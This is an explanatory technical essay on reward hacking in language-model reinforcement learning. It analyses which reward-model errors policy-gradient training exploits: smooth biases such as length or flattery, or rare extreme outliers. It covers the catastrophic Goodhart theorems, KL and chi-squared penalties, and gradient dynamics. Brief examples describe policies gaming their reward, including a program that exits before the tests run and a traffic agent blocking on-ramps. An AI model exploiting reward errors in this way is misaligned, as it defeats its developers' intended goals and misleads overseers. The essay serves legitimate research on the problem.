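# Which reward-model errors policy-gradient training exploits: smooth biases or isolated outliers

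## How a policy is trained on an imperfect reward, and two kinds of reward error

A large language model is first trained on a vast collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model is fluent but awkward to use. For example, Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

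The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality that the designers want. Reward hacking, called overoptimization in some papers, occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The base policy is the model before reinforcement learning.

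Proxy rewards come from several sources. For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic checker. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even these are imperfect, because mathematical checkers usually ignore intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, while tests for code cover only some of the ways a program can fail. A second language model can also act as judge. For open-ended requests, which have no automatic checker, the classic solution is a reward model learned from human judgments.

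### Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the data consist of comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added advice to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious. The reason for the preference was not recorded, so a reward model has to infer from many such pairs which of these traits to reward.

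The usual statistical link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two scores are equal, A is predicted to win half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it is predicted to win 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They fit it by adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

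*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early use of the method, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data was not used to train them with about 70% accuracy. Most of the ranked answers came from the model before reinforcement learning. The comparisons therefore mostly cover the kind of answer the base policy tends to write, and the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores anything stranger.

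### The objective and its exact optimum

With a reward model in hand, the developers can state what training should achieve. Write U(y) for the proxy reward of output y, π for the policy and π₀ for the base policy. For a given prompt, the standard objective is to maximize

E[U(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's outputs, and the second is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so it grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model.

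Training can also set a limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) take this approach in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and in their model the best limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to learn the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL penalties have become less common as developers have shifted towards automatically checked reasoning tasks, and many recipes for such tasks omit them.

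The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short. Put the logarithms in the objective together and it becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They also show what happens without the penalty: the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie.

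The exponential makes this optimal policy very sensitive to large scores. Suppose β is 0.1, ordinary outputs score about 0, and one peculiar output has a base probability of one in a billion. If that output scores 1, the optimal policy still almost never produces it. If it scores 2, its probability is about a third, and if it scores 3, more than 99.9%.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) that the exact calculation requires knowing all the available actions, which here means every possible output. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^500 outputs of 100 tokens.

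### How training moves the policy

What developers run instead is a loop. They draw a batch of prompts, let the current policy write one or more answers to each, score the answers, and nudge the parameters. In the simplest version of the nudge, the policy gradient, each sampled answer y contributes

A(y) · ∇ log π(y).

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. A(y) is the advantage, the amount by which y's proxy reward exceeds the policy's current average. The update makes y more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A common way to include a KL penalty is to subtract β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each answer's reward before computing the advantage.

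The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep each step small. RLOO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are about −2.7, −1.3, 0 and 4, so the answer scoring 3 contributes nothing to the update, even though it scored higher than two of the others. GRPO also compares answers within a group. PPO, the older standard, trains an additional network to predict the reward and limits how far the probabilities can usefully move before the policy draws fresh samples. The simpler methods lose little performance. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient method, beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate while treating the whole answer as a single action.

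Best-of-n uses a reward without changing the policy. It samples n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for its KL divergence from the base policy, which is only about 10 even when n is 60,000. Policy-gradient training has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so small changes can accumulate.

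### Two kinds of reward error

For any output, one can write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true reward and X is the reward error. The split is partly notional, since nobody observes V. Experimenters usually get round this by letting a large reward model play the part of the true reward and training smaller ones to imitate it.

The simplest assumption is that X is noise, independent of V. Gao and colleagues showed that if both are also normally distributed, each point of proxy reward gained raises the expected true reward by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), or half a point if the variances are equal, so the expected true reward never falls as the proxy reward rises. In their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell, so either the errors had a different distribution or they depended on what was in the outputs. The effect of training therefore depends on which outputs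 have errors, as well as on the total amount of error.

A *smooth bias* is a reward error that rises steadily with some trait common among the base policy's outputs. For example, a teacher might give slightly higher marks for each extra page. No essay gets an absurd mark, but every pupil who writes more gains, so a class that pays attention to its marks will drift towards long essays. In learned reward models, the standard examples are biases towards length, a confident tone and flattery.

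An *isolated outlier* is an output, or a tiny set of outputs, with a very large reward error. The base policy is unlikely to produce it, and its score differs sharply from those of similar outputs. Suppose the school replaces the teacher with a scanner, and a software fault gives 9,999 marks to any essay with one particular string of characters in the margin. An essay with almost the same string gets its ordinary mark. A pupil could write for years without triggering the fault, and earlier marks would give no hint of where to look.

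These definitions combine three properties that can vary separately: the size of the error, X; how probable the output is under the base policy; and whether outputs of intermediate score lead up to it, so that a policy could reach it through a series of small improvements.

If a reward has a strong length bias, its error on a 20,000-word reply to a simple question may be enormous, and the base policy may almost never write such a reply. This error belongs to a smooth bias, even though it is as large and rare as an isolated outlier, because the reward rises steadily with length. A 300-word answer scores better than a 200-word one, and a 400-word answer scores better still. At every stage of training, some sampled answers are therefore a little longer than average and earn a positive advantage.

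A code checker might award full marks to any program that quits before the tests begin. Programs that come close to this trick earn no partial credit, so the policy can't learn it gradually. But if the base policy writes such a program once in 200 attempts, the first few batches will contain examples, and the lack of partial credit will hardly matter.

A rare output does not necessarily have a large reward error, either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an automated search for token sequences that one reward model would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored only 2.2, against an average of 0.3, even though its log-probability under their base policy was about −1,340, or roughly one chance in 10^582.

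Intermediate scores can lead a policy towards better outputs, but Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can also settle on a mediocre output and stay there for a very long time if that output starts out much more probable than the best one. The size of a step between two answers also depends on the model, which may represent them similarly even when their text looks quite different.

### What a heavy tail does and does not describe

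Much of the theory on this subject depends on whether reward error is heavy-tailed, because a heavy tail can make the KL penalty ineffective. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity as x grows. This means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A model with a limited output length cannot strictly meet this condition, because it has finitely many outputs and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

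This distribution is of the scores of outputs sampled from the base policy. It doesn't show which outputs got which scores, so a heavy tail is not evidence that the high-scoring outputs are isolated. Suppose the reward error is proportional to length, and the lengths of the base policy's answers follow a heavy-tailed distribution. The error is then heavy-tailed too, even though it comes from one broad trait and every high score has slightly lower ones leading up to it.

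The inference also fails in the other direction, because a light measured tail is compatible with dangerous outliers further out. An isolated outlier can be so improbable that no feasible sample would include it. Kwa and colleagues drew 16,000 answers from a chat model to examine the tail of a reward model's scores. That sample is reasonable for estimating the tail's shape, but far too small to reveal a fault that appears once in a trillion answers, however extreme its score.

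### Which errors does training find?

The exact optimum takes every possible output into account at once, including those no one will ever sample. Training works step by step from the outputs the current policy happens to produce. The optimum gives nearly all the probability to the earlier example of a peculiar output with a base probability of one in a billion and a score of 3, yet ten million samples from the base policy would have only about a 1% chance of containing it. A bias towards longer answers, by contrast, can affect training from the first batch. Each update also changes the policy's output probabilities, so a rare output may become more or less likely during training.

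Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained model can go wrong. The target distribution can be bad, or training can fail to reach the target, which the model may not even be able to represent. With an imperfect reward, these failures can partly offset each other, because a policy that never gets near a bad optimum avoids its worst consequences. The policy may still do badly by exploiting some other error during training. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome in their own setting "depends on RL training dynamics". A proof about the optimum therefore does not establish which errors a policy will exploit when it learns in small steps from its own samples.

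## What the heavy-tail theorems prove about the best possible policy

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail to protect the true reward if the reward error is heavy-tailed. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, but no more true reward than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

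### High reward at almost no KL cost

The central result, Theorem 1, applies to any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite average, such as a reward error X. For any target average and any KL limit above zero, there is another distribution of X that reaches the target and whose KL divergence from the original stays within the limit.

The proof constructs such a distribution. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. Raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, multiplying the probability of each by the same factor, and shrink everything below t slightly to make room. Values above t now turn up a fraction c/t of the time, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

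(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)),

where P(X > t) is the original probability of exceeding the threshold. The logarithm reflects how rare the extreme values were to begin with. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the cost settles at a constant. If the tail is normal, the logarithm grows like t², so the cost rises with the threshold. With a heavy tail, it grows more slowly than t, and the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. It gets cheaper to use rarer and more extreme values.

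As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose the error follows a power law, with P(X > t) = t⁻³ for every t above 1, so that its average is 1.5. With t = 1,000 and c = 1, the probability of an error above 1,000 rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Such errors average 1,500, so the overall average rises by about 1.5, which doubles it. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so if β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.001 points of reward. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, no policy with that KL divergence could raise the average by more than 0.14.

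A higher threshold produces even more error per unit of KL divergence. With t at one million and c at 100, the average error rises by 150 and the KL divergence falls to 0.003.

Theorem 2 shows that a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average of a light-tailed quantity. A light-tailed true reward therefore stays close to the base policy's level while the proxy reward climbs. If the true reward is heavy-tailed too, there is no such guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presented the argument before the paper, notes that the true reward could even go to minus infinity.

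Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. Because the reward depends only on the finished text, one can rescale the probabilities of complete outputs, using one factor for outputs that score above t and another for those below, and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. These define a policy with the high average reward and the small KL divergence. But the theorem allows any next-token probabilities after any text, so it does not show that a particular neural network could represent the policy. It also does not distinguish isolated outliers from the far end of a smooth bias.

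The standard objective therefore has no best policy when U is heavy-tailed. The constant Z in the formula for π* is the base policy's average of exp(U/β), which is then infinite for every β. A real model has finitely many outputs, so Z is finite and an optimum exists, but a few extreme scores can dominate Z.

### Light tails, and selecting for high scores

Theorem 4 covers a more favorable case. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero.

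If the tails of the error X fall faster than an exponential, the optimal policy weights each output by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the weighting by X doesn't change the distribution of V. The policy therefore gets exactly as much true reward as it would by optimizing V alone with the same β, although the errors raise the proxy reward and the KL divergence. For example, if V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, the average true reward rises by 10.

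Kwa and colleagues also studied another kind of optimization, which discards every output whose proxy reward is below a threshold and then raises the threshold. This resembles best-of-n with a very large n. The outcome again depends on the tail of the error. Suppose an output of average quality needs an error above 10 to pass, while an output that is one point better needs an error above 9. If the error follows a standard normal distribution, the better output is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. Under the power law from the earlier example, it is only 1.37 times as likely to pass, and this advantage shrinks as the threshold rises.

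Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. If errors above t + 1 become negligibly likely compared with errors above t as t grows, and the true reward has a finite average and no upper limit, then the average true reward of the surviving outputs grows without limit. Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires the error to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that a large sum of two errors is almost always due to one of them. It also requires the true reward's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. The average true reward of the surviving outputs then returns to the base policy's average.

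The proof of Theorem 5 divides the outputs that pass a high threshold according to their true reward. Most have an ordinary true reward and a huge error. For these, the tail of the error is so flat that a slightly higher or lower true reward hardly affects the chance of passing, so the distribution of true reward stays as it was. Outputs that pass because of an exceptional true reward are too rare to matter, since the true reward has a lighter tail than the error. Outputs that combine a fairly high true reward with a fairly large error are also too rare to matter.

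Both theorems describe a limit, and moderate selection can still help. In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues drew true rewards and errors from known distributions and chose the sample with the highest proxy reward out of n, for n up to 65,536. In most cases the true reward varied twice as much as the error. With normal errors, the chosen sample's true reward kept rising with n. With lognormal and Student-t errors, which have heavier tails, it rose and then fell, and in five cases out of six the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 samples. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, the true reward never rose significantly.

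### When the error depends on quality

Theorems 1 to 3 hold whether or not the error is independent of the true reward. Theorems 4 to 6, which include the reassuring results, need independence, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say "seems to be violated in practice".

The paper's own counterexample shows that a weaker assumption is not enough. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. An output can reach a very high proxy reward through either a very high true reward or ordinary quality and a very large error. Because the error has the larger standard deviation, very large errors are far more common than equally large true rewards, so selecting for very high proxy reward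 picks outputs of ordinary quality.

The average true reward tends to 1, the top of the interval, and not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a little extra quality still helps an output to pass. Their point still holds, since the average would have grown without limit if the error had been equally large for every output. Making the reward perfectly accurate for the best outputs makes selection fail, because errors can no longer raise those outputs' scores.

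A smooth bias, a more familiar kind of dependent error, can do harm without any heavy tail. Suppose, as an invented example, that answer lengths follow a normal distribution under the base policy, and the ideal length is one standard deviation above the average. The true reward falls by one point for each standard deviation of distance from the ideal, while the proxy reward rises by one point for each standard deviation of extra length. With β at 1, the optimal policy's answers have the ideal length on average, and the average true reward rises from −1.17 under the base policy to −0.80. With β at 0.1, the average answer is ten standard deviations longer than the base policy's, and the average true reward drops to −9.

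This policy is much worse than one that has suffered catastrophic Goodhart, which would match the base policy. Its KL divergence is also large, at 50 nats, so a stronger penalty would have prevented the damage. In contrast, no setting of β removes the problem described in Theorem 1.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, which under independence should rule out overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the explanation is dependence, and suggest that outputs with large errors may activate features in the reward model that are undesirable in themselves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) builds on their work with a formalization that does not assume independence and that distinguishes effects of different strength.

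### Would training reach such a policy?

The theorems prove that some policies have a high proxy reward and a tiny KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues describe these as one family of high-scoring policies, not a unique optimum. They think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward might also grow.

The power-law example shows why the objective would do little to keep a policy's KL divergence small. A policy that produced only outputs with errors above 1,000 would have an average error of 1,500 and a KL divergence of about 21 nats. If β is 0.1, its penalty is about 2 points. It therefore scores far higher than the subtle policy, which exploits such errors once in a thousand outputs and gains 1.5. At 21 nats, Theorem 2 no longer implies that the true reward stays near the base policy's level, so the true reward depends on how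 good the extreme outputs actually are.

The subtle policy is a greater concern if developers hold the KL divergence near a fixed target, for instance by adjusting β during training. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that the true reward would then probably end up close to the base policy's. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Once rare exploits account for most of the reward, giving up quality lowers the reward only slightly and leaves more of the KL divergence for extreme exploits. A similar problem arises if the objective applies a bounded function to the average reward, because once that function is near its maximum, the policy can improve the objective mainly by reducing the KL divergence.

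The subtle policy acts like the base policy almost all the time, so observers might not notice anything wrong. The forum post originally said the two were impossible to tell apart by their behaviour. A commenter objected that training would probably have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn such a policy, so developers could see them. The commenter added that if these outputs scored highly enough to reshape the policy despite being so rare, they should be trivial to catch as outliers. The exception would be a model that aims to maximize its reward signal, works out the reward function, and produces the extreme outputs without having tried them, but the commenter considered this much more speculative.

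The post's author called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but remained concerned about future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect. For example, an agent might learn from situations it simulates internally, which would leave no log of rewards to check. The author saw no particular sign that the field was moving in this direction.

The objection looks strong for current methods. In the power-law example, the finished policy would produce an error above 1,000 about once per thousand outputs, while typical errors are between 1 and 2. Anyone who recorded the highest score in each batch would notice. A drift towards longer answers could be harder to catch that way, because no single score has to stand out.

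### Alternatives to the KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward of each output. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, for example, the policy can't make a huge gain at a tiny KL divergence. But a cap can introduce errors if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains and losses if its reward were capped. A cap also doesn't rule out isolated outliers, because even a modest score can let a very rare output dominate the optimal policy if β is small enough.

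The forum post also suggests capping how much more likely any output can become than it was under the base policy. In the power-law example with a cap of 1,000 times, the average error is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the 0.1% of outputs with the largest errors, which average 15. With a cap of 2, the maximum average error is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the base policy. Tightening the cap always lowers this maximum, which tightening a limit on KL divergence does not ensure under a heavy tail. The idea resembles the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016. A quantilizer samples at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base policy's outputs instead of searching for the single best one, which limits the possible loss even if an adversary chooses the errors.

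A softer option is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1,

where the average is over outputs drawn from π. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. In the power-law example, the extreme outputs become a million times as likely, and the logarithm of a million is only 13.8. Since these outputs appear once in a thousand times, they contribute about 0.014 to the KL divergence but 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

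Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this divergence to prove a lower bound on the true reward. Their starting point is that designers choose proxies that track the true reward under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive much as people do. A policy optimized for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let traffic on the highway flow freely and left other cars stranded. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the reward concerned, also under the base policy. Then

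gain in V ≥ (1/r) · [gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder is the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not predict, and its variance under the base policy is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to π can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further gain in proxy reward must come with a gain in true reward. The proof requires both variances to be finite, but it does not require independence or light tails.

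The bound is a reason to subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. If the true reward and the error in the power-law example are independent and have equal variance, the penalty on the subtle policy is about 27 points, compared with a gain of 1.5. But the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some cases no policy makes the right-hand side positive, and then the safest choice is to stay with the base policy.

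They also compared the penalties in practice, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with the best setting for each penalty raised it to 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under chi-squared. These are medians of five runs, and the difference between the penalties is small given that the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The KL penalty gave most of the improvement over the base policy that the chi-squared penalty gave, which suggests that training in this experiment was not exploiting the weakness that Theorem 1 describes. Without a penalty, the true reward fell far below that of the base policy, as one would expect from errors that depend on quality.

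Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, treat all these options as members of one family, the Rényi divergences. Each has an order α and equals

(1/(α − 1)) · log E[(π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1)],

again averaged over outputs from π. As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. At α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, the quantity that a ratio cap limits. For the subtle policy in the power-law example, the three values are 0.013, 6.9 and 13.8.

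Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the reward finite for sub-Weibull tails, where the probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. These include many tails heavier than an exponential, but not power laws, for which the order must be high enough for the tail. Limiting the chi-squared divergence keeps the reward finite when P(X > t) = t⁻³, because the variance is finite. It fails for t⁻¹·⁵, where the variance is infinite, but a ratio cap still works because the mean is finite.

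All the stricter penalties have the drawback that they depend on how rare an output was under the base policy, regardless of whether it is any good. Suppose the base policy finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The chi-squared divergence is then about 1,000, and it would be the same if the output exploited a scoring fault instead of being a correct proof.

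## Why rare outputs pull weakly on the policy gradient

The exact optimum multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β), so a high enough score can make up for any degree of rarity. In a policy-gradient update, however, an output's influence is only proportional to its advantage times its current probability under the policy. Rare outputs therefore have little influence, even when the gradient is exact and covers every possible output.

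### Probability times advantage

The rule is easiest to derive for a policy that is simply a table, with a separate adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, for each output. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)),

where the sum runs over all outputs z. Raising an output's logit by 1 multiplies its probability by about 2.7 relative to every other output.

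The policy gradient averages A(z) · ∇ log π(z) over the outputs that the policy produces. A small increase in θ(y) changes log π(z) at the rate 1 − π(y) if z is y itself, and −π(y) if z is any other output, as *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) sets out. The average is therefore π(y)A(y), minus π(y) times the average advantage. The average advantage is zero by definition, which leaves

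rate of change of θ(y) = π(y) · A(y).

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps make one unit.

The output in the earlier example has a base probability of one in a billion and a score of 3. If a great many ordinary outputs all score 0, its logit at first rises by only three billionths per unit of time. The rise speeds up as the output becomes more likely, but the output takes about 330 million units of time to dominate, and its probability takes half that time to double.

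The delay depends on the algorithm. The natural gradient rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. For a table, this removes the factor π(y), so each logit rises at the rate A(y). *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects this update to models of evolution. The peculiar output would then dominate after about 7 units. After time t, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(t · U(y)), which is exactly the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with β = 1/t. A natural gradient would therefore pass through the optimal policies that the heavy-tail theorems describe. The ordinary gradient, on which the common algorithms for language models build, takes a different path.

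The ordinary gradient eventually reaches the best output if the gradient is exact and the policy is tabular. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) bounds the shortfall in reward after t steps by 5/(t · c²), where c is the lowest probability the best output has had during training. If c is one in a billion, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 5 × 10¹⁹ steps.

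### Outputs that share features

A table with a separate logit for each answer doesn't capture how language models learn. Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so hardly any of the table's logits would ever change. Language models can learn because different answers share internal representations, so training on one answer changes the probability of others.

Shang and colleagues capture this with a linear softmax policy. Each output has a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters. The gradient of the average proxy reward is then the sum of π(z)A(z)φ(z) over all outputs. Taking the inner product with φ(y) gives their Proposition 1:

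rate of change of y's logit = π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all outputs other than y. The first term is the output's own push, and the sum is the push from outputs whose features overlap with its own. If long answers share a feature and tend to have positive advantages, their pushes add up, and even a long answer that the policy has never produced becomes more likely. An isolated outlier whose features overlap with nothing else has only its own push.

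The pull of a smooth bias therefore depends on the total probability of all the outputs with the trait. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, apply the same mathematics to whole behaviours. They analyse a policy that learns only how often to use each of several fixed behaviours. If two behaviours share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common becomes increasingly common relative to the other.

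They also showed that a real language model can change in this way. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Because Alice and Bob were about equally common at the start, this experiment did not test the advantage of the more common behaviour.

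### How hard a heavy tail pulls

The power-law example from the heavy-tail theorems, with P(X > t) = t⁻³, shows how small the pull of extreme errors can be. Suppose, generously, that all outputs with errors above 1,000 share a feature that no other output has, so that their pushes add up. Leaving the true reward aside, their combined push is almost exactly the part of the average error that comes from above the threshold:

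E[X; X > t] = 1.5/t²,

which is 0.0000015 when t is 1,000. Compare this with an ordinary trait that 30% of outputs have and that gives them an average advantage of 0.2. Its push is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 40,000 times as strong.

If each group has one feature of its own and the gradient is exact, the ordinary trait spreads from 30% to 90% of outputs in about 59 units of time, while the extreme outputs need about 670,000 to become common. To match the trait's initial effect on the gradient, a single output with a probability of one in a billion would need an advantage of 60 million.

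Most of the upward push in this example comes from outputs with modest errors. The average error is 1.5, and outputs with errors between 1.5 and 10 supply about 94% of the total push from outputs with positive advantages. Outputs with errors above 1,000 supply less than 0.001%.

For any error distribution with a finite mean, the contribution from errors above the threshold t shrinks to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 uses the closely related fact that t · P(X > t) goes to zero when the mean is finite. So although exploiting extreme errors requires less KL divergence as the errors become rarer and larger, the gradient towards exploiting them also vanishes.

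This can happen very slowly if the tail is heavy enough. If P(X > t) = t⁻¹·¹, the mean is 11, and errors above 1,000 contribute 5.5 of it. Their push would be about 90 times that of the ordinary trait, but they are not especially rare, since about one output in 2,000 would have one.

### A guarantee for errors on rare outputs

Shang and colleagues turn the weak pull of rare outputs into a general guarantee, Proposition 2. They compare two training runs that start from the same policy, one on the proxy reward and the other on the true reward. The two rewards differ only on some set of outputs Z. If the initial probability of Z is at most

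2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

then the two policies stay within ε of each other in total variation distance until time T. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. Δ is the largest reward error in Z, and B is the length of the longest feature vector.

The proof assumes that all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Every advantage then lies between −2 and 2, so no logit can change faster than 2B² per unit of time, and Z's probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(4B²T). While Z remains rare, the errors have little effect on the gradient, because each error is multiplied by the probability of its output. A small difference between the two runs' parameters can grow at a rate of up to 6B², because the runs then compute their gradients at different points. Adding the 4 and the 6 gives the 10 in the exponent.

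The guarantee weakens quickly as training time T increases. With ε = 0.05, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the erroneous outputs can have a total initial probability of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ at T = 3. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues use in their simulations, T = 3 is only 30 steps. Over the 59 units of training time that the ordinary trait needed to spread, the limit would be below 10⁻²⁵⁶, so the guarantee would almost never apply.

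The bound is this strict partly because it covers the worst case, where shared features let updates from common outputs raise the logits of rare ones at the maximum rate. An outlier with unusual features gets little of this effect. In a tabular policy, where each output has its own logit, the gradient on the outlier's logit is at most twice its probability, far below the rate the proof allows for.

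The limit on rewards matters more for heavy tails, because rewards between −1 and 1 rule out the extreme scores in the heavy-tail theorems. Greatly extending the range would make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 has the same effect on exact training as running it 1,000 times as long, so the 10 in the exponent would become 10,000. Proposition 2 therefore supports the claim that training neglects rare outputs with moderate errors, but it does not cover rare outputs with enormous errors.

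The setting is also simpler than real training because it has a single prompt, exact gradients instead of sampled ones, and fixed features, whereas a neural network's features change as it learns.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the proxy reward among the policy's own outputs, raised to the power −1/3. The theorem applies to neural networks that write text one token at a time, although it too assumes exact gradients and bounded rewards. The argument builds on *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), which shows that a prompt contributes almost nothing to the expected gradient if its likely answers all get similar scores.

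Suppose a reward gives 1 to a single output that the model produces with probability one in a billion, and 0 to everything else. The reward's variance is also about one in a billion, so the lower bound on the training time is 1,000 times some constant. This is far weaker than the delay in the table, but it holds for a much wider class of models. The theorem is less informative if the reward also has a length bias, because the bias creates variance among common outputs. The overall reward can then rise quickly, and the theorem can't be used to predict what happens to the outlier.

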